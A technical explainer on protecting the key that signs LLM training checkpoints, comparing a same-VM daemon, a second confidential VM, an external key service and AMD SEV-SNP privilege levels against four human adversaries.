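# Isolating the checkpoint signer from training code with VM privilege levels

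## What a checkpoint signature says and who might falsify it

Training a large language model takes weeks or months, and the training software saves its progress at intervals. Each save, called a checkpoint, is a set of files containing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and sometimes the optimizer's working state. Engineers restart from a checkpoint after a crash, and the model that a developer releases is also a checkpoint.

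A digital signature on a checkpoint lets an outside party, the verifier, confirm that the files are the ones a particular key's holder signed. If the training runs inside a confidential virtual machine, which the processor shields from whoever runs the server, the hardware can also supply evidence of which machine image made that key. But the signer, the code that holds the key and produces the signatures, then runs alongside the training software, which is large, changes often and may be hostile. AMD and Intel processors can divide one confidential virtual machine into parts with different privilege levels, so a developer could in principle put the signer in a part that the training software cannot reach.

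### Terms

Signature schemes work on short inputs, so the signer first hashes the checkpoint with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which returns a 32-byte digest. Changing one bit of one weight gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same digest. The signer then uses a private key to sign the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone able to use the private key signed this digest, but it doesn't show how the weights were produced.

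A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor is the host software that creates VMs, gives them memory and decides when each one runs. Inside the VM, the guest kernel, usually Linux, similarly manages the VM's own programs and devices. On ordinary servers, the hypervisor can read and change everything in the VM.

A confidential VM takes that power away. In AMD's version, described in *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the memory controller encrypts the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, the processor encrypts the guest's registers whenever the guest pauses, and further checks catch any attempt to alter or swap its memory. The hypervisor can still withhold resources from the guest or switch it off. Intel's equivalent is TDX. Some recent GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, can also join the protected area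 (*PAL*M*, 2026). Without them, training at this scale inside a confidential VM would hardly be practical.

The launch measurement is a hash of the memory with which the VM starts. On AMD hardware the Secure Processor, a separate microcontroller on the chip, computes it page by page. Each new value depends on the last:

D(next) = SHA-384( D(current), SHA-384(page contents), page address, page type, access permissions )

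In a typical launch, those pages hold the firmware, the Linux kernel, the small file system for early boot and the kernel's command line. Changing any byte, or the order of the bytes, changes the final value.

The attestation report is about one kilobyte long and contains the launch measurement, the platform's firmware versions and 64 bytes that the guest chooses. The Secure Processor signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to AMD. Intel's report has a similar field, and a separate Intel component turns the report into a signed "quote" that outsiders can verify.

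### The running example

In this section's example, one confidential VM with eight GPUs trains a model of 70 billion parameters and stores each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. The checkpoint holds only the weights, so it is 140 GB, and its digest is 32 bytes. Saving the optimizer state as well would add about 840 GB, since *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) puts the GPU memory that the common Adam optimizer takes at six times that of the weights.

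A single VM is also smaller than a real pretraining setup. The Apertus project, which trains open models on the Alps supercomputer in Switzerland, used 512 nodes for its latest 70-billion-parameter model, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). One VM is closer to the scale of a fine-tuning job, but it is enough to study where to keep the signing key.

### The baseline scheme

In the simplest design the key lives in the training VM itself.

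1. The host starts the VM, and the Secure Processor computes the launch measurement.
2. The signer, running inside the VM, generates a key pair. The private key stays in the VM's memory.
3. The verifier sends a random number. The signer hashes it together with the public key, puts the result in the 64 free bytes and requests an attestation report.
4. Whenever the training software writes a checkpoint, the signer takes its digest and signs it with the private key.
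5. The verifier receives the checkpoint, the signature, the public key and the report. It follows the certificates back to AMD, compares the launch measurement with the value it expects, confirms that the debugging mode is off and the firmware recent, and recomputes the hash in the free bytes. Then it hashes the 140 GB for itself and checks the signature against the public key.

Other work already binds keys to attestation reports this way. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes a typical use of the report's free bytes, in which a guest fills them with a hash of its public key. *CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential VMs, uses the same binding but makes a new key at every boot, so its user has to attest the machine again after each restart. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a design for inference,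 also signs hashes of model weights this way. It attests one key and reuses it because a fresh hardware report for every output would add much more overhead.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, is the closest built system on the training side. It attaches a client to the training pipeline. The client hashes every artifact that goes in or comes out and signs the record with a key generated in the protected environment. The prototype ran on Intel TDX with two fine-tuning jobs, both on models far smaller than 70 billion parameters, and added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests.

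Instead of using a long-lived key, the signer could put each checkpoint's digest directly into the free bytes of a new attestation report. Checkpoints are rare enough that the overhead would not matter much. But this would do little to prevent falsification, because a compromised guest kernel could request a report over a false digest as easily as it could misuse a key.

### Code that changes after launch

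A verifier who completes all five steps knows that a VM with the expected launch measurement requested a report over this public key, and that someone who could use the private key signed this digest. The verifier would also like to conclude that only the honest signer ever had the key, and that it signed only real checkpoints from the run. The baseline's whole weakness is that it doesn't support this stronger conclusion, because the launch measurement covers only the start of the VM. As Asad and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover files loaded later from a mounted disk, code loaded later from the network, or changes to running programs.

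A training workload includes a framework such as PyTorch and the packages it depends on, custom GPU kernels (small programs that run on the GPU, unrelated to the guest kernel), and data loaders that parse enormous numbers of files from elsewhere. The workload runs on top of the container image, the GPU driver and the guest kernel that loads the driver. Of all these, a typical launch measurement covers only the guest kernel as it was at boot.

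The list also changes during a run. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that during the first Apertus campaign, a GPU driver fault forced restarts, and a runtime compiler kept crashing until the engineers built a custom container with a patched copy. They later moved to a newer PyTorch release. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the run also used Triton, a tool that compiles GPU kernels while the job is running. This matters more for attestation because part of the code did not exist in its final form when the job began. For the next generation of models, the operators upgraded the cluster's operating system and GPU driver midway through the project.

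Such changes are common at ByteDance. Over three months and 778,135 training jobs, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 deliberate restarts to change code or data, 17.3% of all recorded incidents. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, partly because of faults and partly because engineers kept adjusting it. Engineers make these changes because optimizations that work in small tests often perform poorly at full scale, and because later stages of training need different code from earlier ones. They may also change a setting or skip a batch of data after a sudden spike in the loss.

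ByteDance's platform applies many of these changes in place, keeping the same machines and runtime environment, because that is up to eleven times faster than a full restart. Neither ByteDance nor the Apertus project describes training in confidential VMs. An in-place update would be awkward in a confidential VM because it would change the code without changing the launch measurement.

People also write less and less of this code themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. Google's chief executive said in April that AI generated 75% of his company's new code, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Neither figure is specific to training code.

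Measuring the workload too is worth doing and narrows the gap. A measured guest kernel can check the hash of the file system it mounts, which extends the chain from launch to the programs on disk. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a full training record would have to include: data versions, scripts and commits, dependency lockfiles, the container image's digest, hyperparameters, and driver and toolchain versions, all tied to the digest of the resulting model. However, the verifier needs a correct expected value for every revision, which requires byte-identical builds, and a hash of files on disk still would not cover Triton's output. The main limitation is that a hash identifies software without showing that it is sound, so a verifier who knows exactly which version of a GPU driver was running still can't tell whether someone exploited it.

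If an attacker has broken into the VM, nothing else in the baseline protects the signing key. Unless the VM uses AMD's privilege levels, the hardware treats all the code in it the same, and the guest kernel can read every page of guest memory, including the one that holds the private key. An attacker who breaks in before step 3 can have the hardware attest the attacker's own key, and one who breaks in later can use a key that already has a good report. Requesting a new report in the third week would not reveal the break-in, because the Secure Processor fixes the launch measurement when the launch finishes and the later report repeats it.

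### Four adversaries

Spoczynski and colleagues describe an attacker who wants a legitimate signature on a tampered model or its metadata, which is also the right threat to consider for checkpoints. Whether a design prevents this depends on who the attacker is, and there are four cases to assess separately.

The host operator runs the server and its hypervisor, and controls the disks and the network. Confidential VMs are designed to protect against this adversary, and the baseline defends well against it. Replacing the 140 GB checkpoint on disk causes a digest mismatch, and launching a modified VM image changes the launch measurement. The operator can still attack in two ways. First, it can present an old checkpoint to the verifier as the newest one, since a signature over a bare digest contains no date or step number. (*CVM-Store* relies on a trusted external counter to reject restored copies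 of its VMs, and a checkpoint signer could similarly sign a step count along with the digest.) Second, it can feed malformed files to a data loader to try to gain a foothold inside the VM. AMD's threat model excludes physical attacks on the chip or the memory bus.

A compromised training process is a program inside the VM that an attacker controls with only an ordinary user's rights. The attacker could gain control through a poisoned package or a parsing flaw in a data loader, and can then alter the weights before they are hashed. If the signer is a library in the same process, the attacker can also copy the private key or use it in place to sign any digest. The guest kernel still keeps the attacker out of the memory of other users' processes.

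A compromised guest kernel removes that last barrier. An attacker might take over the kernel through a bug in the GPU driver, or from a training process through some other kernel flaw. The attacker can then read and write the memory of every process in the VM, whichever user owns it. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the processor decrypts memory for any code running in the guest. AMD's privilege levels address this attacker in particular, and AMD's attestation report has a field for the level that requested the report.

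The training operator, who is the developer or someone on its staff, can falsify a record without breaking in, because the operator chooses the training code and has legitimate administrative access to the VM. The motive could be to hide a breach of a rule about permitted data or computing power, or to hide that a benchmark score might depend on having trained on the test questions. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assumes a similar opponent, a malicious trainer who controls the script, the data pipeline, memory and storage, and who wants a record that contains forged information but passes verification. In the baseline, such an operator can train a model elsewhere by other means, copy its 140 GB checkpoint into the attested VM and have the signer sign it, and every check in step 5 will succeed.

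Liu and Sharma's system places a signing component, an obfuscated program, next to the untrusted trainer. They state that they assume the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it undetected. A signer behind a hardware boundary would depend on the processor for this protection instead of on obfuscation. It would still need a source for the digest, which in the baseline is software that the operator controls.

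## Key theft, key misuse and the separate signing process

An attacker can get a valid signature onto a bad checkpoint in three ways. In theft, the attacker copies the private key out of the signer's memory and signs with the copy. In misuse, the key stays in the signer's memory, but the signer uses it to sign a digest that the attacker chose. In a false statement, the signer signs the digest of a real checkpoint along with an untrue description, such as one that omits some of the training data. Separating the signer from the training code mainly prevents theft. It does much less to prevent misuse and almost nothing to prevent false statements.

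### Why hiding the key is not enough

Suppose the signer runs as a separate program and performs one operation: it receives a 32-byte digest and returns a signature. An honest save and an attack then go like this:

1. The training software writes the checkpoint for step 40,000, computes its digest d₁ and sends d₁ to the signer.
2. The signer signs d₁ with the private key and returns the signature.
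3. An attacker who has taken over the training process picks another 140 GB file, perhaps a copy of the model with a backdoor, and computes its digest d₂.
4. The attacker sends d₂ to the signer over the same connection.
5. The signer signs d₂ and returns the signature.

The attacker now has a signature that passes every check in the baseline scheme, even though the private key never left the signer. Both digests are 32 random-looking bytes that don't show which file they came from, so the signer had no basis for rejecting the attacker's. A program that keeps its key secret but signs whatever digest a caller sends is called a signing oracle.

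The standard definition of a secure signature scheme allows for this. It describes a game in which an adversary knows the public key and may ask a signing oracle for signatures on any messages at all. If Q is the set of messages the adversary asked about, the adversary wins by producing a message m and a signature s such that

Verify(public key, m, s) = accept, and m is not in Q.

The scheme is secure if no adversary with realistic computing power wins with more than negligible probability. In the attack above, d₂ is in Q, so the attacker did not forge a signature under this definition. A longer key or a better algorithm would not prevent the attack.

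Because checkpoints are rare, the signer can number its signatures, log them and refuse to issue more than one an hour. If a run saved 200 checkpoints and the log lists 201 signatures, someone can look for the extra one. But an attacker who alters the weights before the training software hashes them, or who sends d₂ in place of d₁, causes no extra request, so the count doesn't reveal the attack.

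The signer can sign false statements once it signs more than the checkpoint's digest. A verifier would also like the record to include the run's name, the step number, the code version and a hash of the training data. The signer can supply some of this information itself, such as how many records it has signed, but it has to take the rest from the training workload. If the training operator adds a benchmark's test questions to the data and reports only the hash of the original data set, the signer will sign a record with the wrong data hash, and checking the digest more carefully won't reveal the error because the digest is correct.

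### What theft adds

Preventing key theft is useful even if an attacker can still misuse the key through the signer, because such misuse is easier to detect and stop than use of a stolen key. The attacker needs a connection to the signer while it is running. Every bad signature passes through the signer, which can log it, and the signatures stop when engineers remove the attacker or shut the machine down.

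An attacker who steals the key has none of these limits. They can sign on any computer, including one with no confidential VM, even a year after the run has ended, and can put any date or step number in the record. None of these signatures appears in the signer's log. The theft also casts doubt on the genuine signatures, because a verifier who learns of it can't tell from the signatures alone which ones came before it.

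Attestation makes a stolen key more valuable, because the report that vouches for the public key still verifies after the private key has leaked. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without pooling their data. If an organisation extracts the attested key of its network connection from a confidential VM, it can send any model update it likes and still appear to be the attested machine. *ExclaveFL* proposes keeping no secrets in the VM's memory and having AMD's Secure Processor sign a record of each training task. That needs firmware changes, so the paper uses a stand-in, a software version of a security chip that holds the key and runs at a more privileged level of the same VM than the training code. Creating and signing a report takes 4 milliseconds. The digest in the report still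 comes from software on the training side.

Even a suspected theft can disrupt a company and its users, as a case from April 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes an automated job that signed the company's Mac applications and had access to the signing certificate. On 31 March the job downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably didn't get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job ran the malicious code and received the certificate. It still revoked the certificate, published new builds and told all Mac users to update by 8 May.

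By default, macOS blocks newly downloaded software that Apple has not notarized, whoever signed it. OpenAI could therefore look for misuse of the old certificate by reviewing every notarization under it. It found nothing unexpected and had Apple refuse new ones. A checkpoint signer could get a similar check from a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. If verifiers accept only signatures that appear in the log, a thief has to post the forged ones there too, and the developer can detect the theft as long as someone reads the log.

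### The same rule in software builds

Software developers faced this problem earlier, on the servers that compile programs for release. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, 2025) is an industry project that publishes guidelines for such servers. It released version 1.2 of its specification in November 2025. SLSA uses "tenant" for an untrusted customer of the build platform, who decides the steps of a build. The control plane is the part of the platform that starts each build, and the tenant can't alter it. It issues provenance, a record of how the software was built that includes the output's digest, the platform and the inputs.

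The SLSA specification's build track has three levels. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 requires a hosted platform to generate and sign it. Level 3 also requires that the signing key be inaccessible to the environment that runs the tenant's build steps. The specification describes the corresponding threat as an attacker who would "use or exfiltrate" the key, so the rule covers direct use of the key as well as copying.

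At Level 3 the control plane must also generate or verify every field in the provenance. The main exception is that the tenant may supply the names and digests of the output files, and the control plane doesn't have to check that the build produced them. A Level 3 platform may therefore act as a signing oracle for the digests.

SLSA lists the forged output digest among its threats but comments that "this is not a problem", because any build could produce a given file by copying it from input to output. In SLSA's example, a malicious build from the repository evil/my-package claims the digest of a genuine package built from good/my-package. The attacker gains nothing, because the control plane, not the build, fills in the repository field. A verifier who expects good/my-package therefore rejects the record whatever digest it contains.

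### How far the rule carries over to training

The same rule about the signing key applies to training. A training workload is a long series of steps that the tenant defines, and like a compiler, it doesn't need to hold the key.

SLSA's exception for digests is a poor fit for checkpoints. It works for software because the verifier can learn most of what they want to know from the repository field. They can read the source code and the build steps, and if the build is reproducible they can run it again and compare the output. Repeating a training run takes as much compute as the first run and, as Guo and colleagues note, may give different weights even from the same code and data. For checkpoints, the copying that SLSA allows is itself the fraud, since a training operator can use it to have the baseline's signer sign a model trained elsewhere.

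SLSA Level 3 ensures that a well-intentioned build runs securely, but it doesn't stop a producer from running a risky one. SLSA also doesn't address producers who deliberately make malicious software, so its assurances don't cover the training operator described in the previous section, who is such a producer.

SLSA is also hard to apply to long runs. Level 3 requires a fresh environment for every build and a full list of the external inputs a tenant passes in. In another of SLSA's examples, a project owner logs in to a running build and alters it. The provenance must list the login as an input, and the verifier then rejects the build because that input is unexpected. This is reasonable for a twenty-minute job. For the ByteDance job that went through 28 runs in ten days, a strict verifier would reject nearly everything, and a lenient one would need a policy for telling ordinary repairs from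 tampering.

Checking which component filled in each field is a practice that transfers well. A checkpoint signer can supply its own count of signatures, the hash of the previous record and the launch measurement. The workload supplies the step number, the data hash and the checkpoint's digest unless the designer arranges otherwise, so the record should mark those three as unverified values from the workload.

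### A signing daemon under its own user ID

The easiest way to follow the rule is to run the signer as a daemon (a background program) in the same confidential VM as the training software, but under a different user account. Suppose the training software runs as the user "train" and the signer as "signer". At boot, the signer makes and attests its key pair as in the baseline, then opens a Unix socket, which lets other programs on the same machine connect to it. The training software connects, sends 32 bytes and receives a signature.

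Page tables and a kernel permission check keep the training process from reading the key. The processor's page tables give each process its own view of memory, so an ordinary pointer in the training program can't refer to the signer's pages. For debugging, Linux also lets one process read another's memory through the ptrace interface and the file /proc/PID/mem. Before allowing either, the kernel compares the two processes' user and group IDs. If they differ, the reading process needs the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability. The signer can also mark itself as non-dumpable, so that even another process running as the user "signer" needs that capability.

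In May 2026 an attacker used this route against TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, by getting malicious code into its release job. According to SLSA (2026), the code arrived through a poisoned cache that the release job shared with less trusted jobs, and it took a login token from the memory of the runner, the program that executes the job. Appwrite, a software company, reports, citing TanStack's postmortem, that the code found the runner's process and read its memory through /proc. Linux would have blocked the read if the runner had belonged to another user and the malicious code had had neither root nor debugging rights.

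The signer's socket also needs protection. File permissions control who can connect to it, and when a program connects, the kernel gives the signer the caller's process number, user ID and group ID, which the caller can't fake. But these values identify an account, and a poisoned package inside the training process runs under the same account as the rest of the training code, so the signer would accept its requests too. Restricting the socket to a small helper program under a third account would keep the training process from calling the signer directly, but the helper would still hash whatever files the training process had written.

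The training user must also have no access to the device file that programs use to request attestation reports. Otherwise, a compromised training process could generate its own key pair and have the hardware attest to it, bypassing the signer. The attestation report identifies the VM but not the process inside it, so a verifier would not detect the problem.

With these precautions in place, a training process with ordinary rights can't steal the key. Several things that are common on training machines undo the protection:

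- Root, the administrator account, can read the signer's memory directly, switch to the signer's user ID, or replace the daemon with a modified copy and restart it. Code that is root inside a container usually has fewer powers than this, but it has nearly all of them if someone started the container in privileged mode.
- Debugging rights are enough without root. Engineers who need to find out why a job has hung use tools that read the memory of running processes, and the simplest way to make such a tool work is to grant CAP_SYS_PTRACE. A training process that inherits this right can read the key.
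- A kernel module is code that runs inside the kernel with access to all of the VM's memory. Whoever can load one can read the key. The GPU driver is a module, so switching modules off altogether isn't an option.
- A kernel exploit gives an ordinary process the same access without anyone's permission.

Linux has settings that narrow these gaps. The Yama security module can forbid ptrace attachment to everyone, including root, until the next reboot. The kernel can refuse to load modules that lack an approved signature. The signer can put its key in memory that the kernel removes from its own general map, so a bug that only leaks kernel-readable memory would not expose it. These settings are worth having, but an attacker who runs code in the kernel can still switch them off or build a new mapping to the key, because the kernel itself enforces them.

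The daemon is weak against the training operator because the operator normally has root. A developer could build the VM image so that nobody can log in as root and include that image in the launch measurement, but the engineers who keep a run going when drivers fail would then have to work without administrative access.

### A signer in a second confidential VM

The next step is to give the signer its own VM, with a separate kernel and no GPU, GPU driver or Python packages. The processor encrypts this VM's memory with a different key from the training VM's. Even an attacker who controls the training VM's kernel can't reach the signer. AMD's privilege levels offer a similar barrier inside a single VM, but the second VM needs only ordinary confidential-VM support.

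It also fixes some problems with the baseline's attestation. The signer's image is small and doesn't need to change during a run, so its launch measurement covers nearly everything that will execute there. A verifier can inspect that one image and expect the same measurement throughout the run. Engineers can restart the training VM without replacing the signing key.

The price is a channel through hostile territory. Two confidential VMs have no encrypted memory in common, so everything between them passes through the hypervisor, as network traffic or through pages that both VMs leave unencrypted. The hypervisor can read, alter, repeat or drop any message. It could also connect a training VM of its own to the signer and ask for signatures. The signer therefore has to find out who is calling:

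1. The signer sends the training VM a random number.
2. The training VM generates a key pair for the connection and ties its public key to an attestation report, just as the baseline does for the signing key.
3. The signer checks the report as the baseline's verifier would, against a list of permitted launch measurements.
4. From then on the signer accepts requests only over an encrypted connection that uses this key, with a counter in each message so that the hypervisor can't replay an old one.

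Checking the signer's identity from the training VM is less important here than usual. A fake signer can't make a signature that matches the genuine signer's public key, so its first reply fails the training VM's signature check.

Step 4 still has a weak point, because a compromised guest kernel can copy the connection's private key from the training VM's memory, where the baseline kept the signing key. Guo and colleagues describe this leak. It does less harm than the theft of the signing key, since the thief still has to send every request to the signer, which logs it and can cut the connection off. The designer could also require a new attestation report with each request, with the digest in the report's free bytes. Guo and colleagues measured less than 7 milliseconds to fetch a report from AMD's Secure Processor, which is negligible compared with the time it takes to write 140 GB. A copied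 connection key would then be useless outside the training VM. This would not stop an attacker who is still inside the VM, because the new report repeats the old launch measurement.

Running the signer in a second VM makes the key harder to steal, but the signer will still sign any hash the training code submits unless it obtains the checkpoint files and hashes them itself. The separation also means little if the training operator can log in to the signer's VM. The VM image should have no login at all, and the verifier should check for that in the measurement.

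Nobody seems to have published a checkpoint signer of this kind, but its components exist. Guo and colleagues run separate confidential VMs on Azure for local training, for adding privacy noise and for combining the results. On GPT-2 (124 million parameters), the job took 11,897 seconds with this setup and 10,721 without protection. Communication and coordination between the machines account for 697 of the 1,176 extra seconds, because the VMs send each other whole models. A signer that receives only digests would avoid that delay.

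The COCONUT-SVSM project develops a small program for the most privileged level of a confidential VM. Its development plan lists a "Service-VM mode" in which this software would be the only operating system in a confidential VM and would serve other confidential VMs over a channel that the hypervisor provides. This would suit a signer well. The code is mostly in Rust, which rules out many memory errors, and the project intends to run services as separate processes and isolate cryptographic keys from the rest of the system. But the service-VM mode is still only planned, and the plan doesn't specify how such a VM would authenticate its callers. Secure timekeeping and persistent storage, which a signer would want for dates and for surviving a restart, are also still to be done.

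### An external key service

The signer could also run outside the server, as a network service that manages keys for many clients and answers only attested ones. Callers prove what they are much as they do in the second-VM design. The main difference is that a company's security department, a cloud provider or an outside auditor could run the service, keep its log and set the conditions for a signature.

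Two versions of this idea are easy to confuse, but they differ in how well they protect the key from theft. The service can either attest the caller and then hand over the key, or keep the key and return signatures.

PALÆMON, which Gregor, Ozga and colleagues built and tested in *Trust Management as a Service* (2020), gives the key itself to the application. It identifies an application by a hash of its code and of the files it can access. A policy specifies which applications may receive which secrets and on which machines, and the service passes a secret to the application as a command-line argument, an environment variable or part of a file. The applications run in Intel SGX enclaves, protected areas that each hold a single program and shut out the operating system, so fairly little code can reach the secret. If the recipient is a whole confidential VM, the guest kernel and the training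 operator can reach the key, and the design protects against theft no better than the baseline. It does improve continuity, because a restarted VM can fetch the same key again.

PALÆMON's handling of insiders is more useful for checkpoints. Nobody can change a policy alone, because a board votes on each change. If up to f members may be dishonest, a change needs f + 1 approvals, which ensures that at least one honest member has agreed. Some members can have a veto. The service runs in a protected environment, so its clients can attest it and don't have to trust the company that operates it. One use that motivated the design came from machine learning. A software company wanted to limit how many models a customer could produce with its training program, and the customer might reset the program to an earlier state to get round the limit. The same kind of reset could defeat a cap on the number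 of checkpoint signatures.

A checkpoint signing service could combine such a board with a key that never leaves the service. If an outside auditor had a veto, the training operator could no longer approve new training code alone. This improves on the second VM, where the operator may well be the one who writes the list of permitted measurements. The veto's value depends on how specific the policy is. If the policy names the exact version of the training code, the board at a company like ByteDance could face several votes a day on a single job, and members would soon approve changes without reading them. If it names only the base image and lets any script run on top, the board rarely has to meet, but the operator can have the service sign anything.

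The service also can't detect changes made to the training VM after the launch measurement, so an attacker who breaks into the VM in the third week gains its right to call the service. The TanStack attacker similarly took the release job's identity token from the runner's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious packages. SLSA reports that the packages carried provenance naming the correct repository and workflow. The attacker didn't need a long-lived signing key because the outside services trusted the release job's credential.

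A central service is a bigger target as well. In a draft of further guidelines, SLSA points out that access to provenance signing makes a build platform attractive to attackers. A service that signs for every training run in a company is attractive for the same reason. Signing also stops when the network fails, but this is a small nuisance for checkpoints because the training software can keep running and submit its digests later.

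### The designs against the four adversaries

"Theft" means copying the signing key, and "misuse" means getting a signature on a digest the attacker chose. The table assumes that the second VM's image allows no logins, and that the external service does not release its key and belongs to someone other than the training operator. It also assumes that both signers accept digests from the training VM without reading the files.

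| Design | Adversary | Theft | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Host operator | No, unless it first breaks into the VM | No, unless it first breaks into the VM |
| Separate process | Compromised training process | No, if it lacks root and debugging rights | Yes |
| Separate process | Compromised guest kernel | Yes | Yes |
| Separate process | Training operator | Yes, with root | Yes |
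| Second confidential VM | Host operator | No | No, if the signer attests its callers |
| Second confidential VM | Compromised training process | No | Yes |
| Second confidential VM | Compromised guest kernel | No | Yes, but each request reaches the signer's log |
| Second confidential VM | Training operator | No | Yes |
| External key service | Host operator | No | No, if the service attests its callers |
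| External key service | Compromised training process | No | Yes |
| External key service | Compromised guest kernel | No | Yes, until the service cuts the VM off |
| External key service | Training operator | No | Yes, within whatever code the policy permits |

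## How AMD's VM privilege levels divide a virtual machine

Running the signer in a second confidential VM keeps it out of the training code's reach, but every message to it has to pass through the hypervisor. AMD's SEV-SNP processors can provide similar isolation within a single VM, where the signer and training code can share encrypted memory. They give the VM four privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. The signer would run at VMPL0, and the guest kernel and all the training software would run together at VMPL1 or VMPL2.

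A confidential VM doesn't get this protection automatically. In the AMD talk *SVSM*, Lendacky (2024) reports that Linux guests on KVM, Linux's built-in hypervisor, ran at VMPL0 at the time. A signer in such a VM is as exposed as it is in the baseline.

### The reverse map table

When a program in a VM reads memory, the processor translates the address twice. The guest kernel's page tables turn the program's address into a guest physical address, a location in what the VM treats as its own memory. The hypervisor's nested page tables then turn this into a system physical address, a location in the server's actual memory. SEV-SNP adds a lookup in the reverse map table (RMP), which has one 16-byte entry for every 4 KB page of the server's memory and so takes up about 0.4% of it.

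Software can change the RMP only through special instructions or requests to the Secure Processor. As Asad and colleagues describe it, an entry records:

- whether the page belongs to a VM, and to which one
- the guest physical address at which the page should appear
- whether the VM has accepted the page, a step called validation
- whether the page holds saved processor registers
- whether each of the four levels may read, write or execute the page

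Suppose code at VMPL2 writes to one of the VM's encrypted pages. After translating the address through the guest kernel's page tables and the nested page tables, the processor looks up the page's entry in the RMP. It confirms that the page belongs to this VM, sits at the right guest address and has the validated bit set, then checks VMPL2's write permission. The write succeeds only if both sets of page tables and the RMP allow it. An attacker with a kernel exploit can rewrite the guest kernel's page tables, but the RMP check still applies.

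The permissions cover only private pages, which the VM encrypts. A VM also has unencrypted pages for exchanging data with the hypervisor, and the processor skips the RMP check when the guest uses those. The RMP describes only the server's main memory, so its permissions don't cover the copy of the weights in the GPUs' memory.

### Accepting a page and granting access to it

A new page reaches the guest kernel in four steps:

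1. The hypervisor uses the RMPUPDATE instruction to assign a physical page to the VM at a particular guest address. The hardware clears the page's validated bit.
2. Code at VMPL0 accepts the page with the PVALIDATE instruction, which sets the bit.
3. VMPL0 now has full access to the page, and the other three levels have none.
4. VMPL0 uses the RMPADJUST instruction to give VMPL2 access.

If VMPL0 stops after step 3, the page stays closed to the rest of the VM. A signer's memory is therefore private by default.

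Any level can use RMPADJUST, but only to change permissions for less privileged levels. VMPL2 can adjust VMPL3's access, for example, but not its own or VMPL1's. The caller also can't grant a permission it lacks. A compromised kernel at VMPL2 could share its own pages with VMPL3, but it could not use RMPADJUST to give itself or VMPL3 access to the signer's memory.

*Provide SEV-SNP support for running under an SVSM* (Lendacky, 2024) changes the Linux kernel so that it can run below VMPL0. Lendacky names two operations that the hardware reserves for VMPL0: PVALIDATE and the form of RMPADJUST that marks a page as holding saved registers. A kernel routinely needs the first to accept memory and the second to start additional virtual CPUs, so a kernel at VMPL2 must rely on a program at VMPL0 to perform them.

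AMD calls this program the secure VM service module, or SVSM. AMD's *Secure VM Service Module for SEV-SNP Guests* (2026) specifies how a guest kernel calls the SVSM and leaves its internal design to implementers. COCONUT-SVSM is one implementation, and a signer could be one of its services.

The SVSM has to check the kernel's requests, because accepting every one would undo the separation. When the kernel asks it to validate a page, the specification requires the SVSM to reject any address in its own memory. The SVSM must also fill the page with zeros before giving the kernel access. AMD added this requirement in May 2023 to keep VMPL0's data from leaking to less privileged levels.

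The zeroing blocks an attack by the hypervisor and a compromised guest kernel working together. The hypervisor takes the physical page that holds the signing key and reassigns it to the same VM at an address the kernel controls. This clears the validated bit but leaves the encrypted contents in place. They would still decrypt correctly because the encryption depends on the VM's key and the page's physical location, which haven't changed. If the SVSM validated the page and gave it to the kernel without zeroing it, the kernel could read the signing key.

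The specification doesn't state the same rule for pages that the SVSM no longer needs and returns to the kernel, so a signer would have to erase any key material from those pages first.

### Privilege levels and rings

x86 processors already separate kernel code from user programs with privilege rings. The kernel runs in ring 0 and ordinary programs run in ring 3. The VMPLs are a separate division, and a virtual CPU always has both a ring and a level.

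| | VMPL0 | VMPL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring 0 (kernel mode) | Core of the SVSM | Guest kernel, GPU driver |
| Ring 3 (user mode) | Services, possibly including the signer | Training programs, including those running as root |

Moving from ring 3 to ring 0 gives an attacker the guest kernel's powers but doesn't change the attacker's VM privilege level (VMPL). Root access, debugging rights and kernel modules all defeated the separate signing process, but none of them lets a program at VMPL2 access VMPL0's memory.

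Asad and colleagues draw the guest's applications at VMPL3, below a kernel at VMPL2. In practice, applications would more likely share the kernel's level, because programs call the kernel constantly and every change of level has to go through the hypervisor. For example, NestedSGX, the system presented in *The Road to Trust* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), runs the guest kernel in ring 0 and its applications in ring 3, both at VMPL1. At VMPL0, it runs a security monitor in ring 0 and protected programs, called enclaves, in ring 3.

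### One saved state per level

A virtual CPU that runs at two levels needs two sets of registers. Whenever the virtual CPU stops, the processor saves its registers to an encrypted page called a VM save area, or VMSA. The VMSA contains the address of the next instruction, the stack pointer, the general registers, the location of the page tables and the level at which the virtual CPU runs. With an SVSM at VMPL0 and a guest kernel at VMPL2, each virtual CPU has two VMSAs, one for each level.

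To switch levels, the hypervisor resumes the virtual CPU from the other VMSA. It chooses which VMSA to run but can't read or alter its contents. The guest kernel can't choose where VMPL0's code starts either, because that code continues from where it last stopped.

The VMSA sets a virtual CPU's level, so any software that could create a VMSA could create a virtual CPU at VMPL0. A compromised kernel would write 0 in the level field and put the address of its own code in the instruction pointer. The hardware prevents this by letting only software at VMPL0 turn a page into a VMSA. When the kernel asks for a new virtual CPU, the SVSM first removes every other level's access to the proposed page so that it can't be changed during the checks. The SVSM then rejects the request if the page specifies level 0 or any other level more privileged than the kernel's own.

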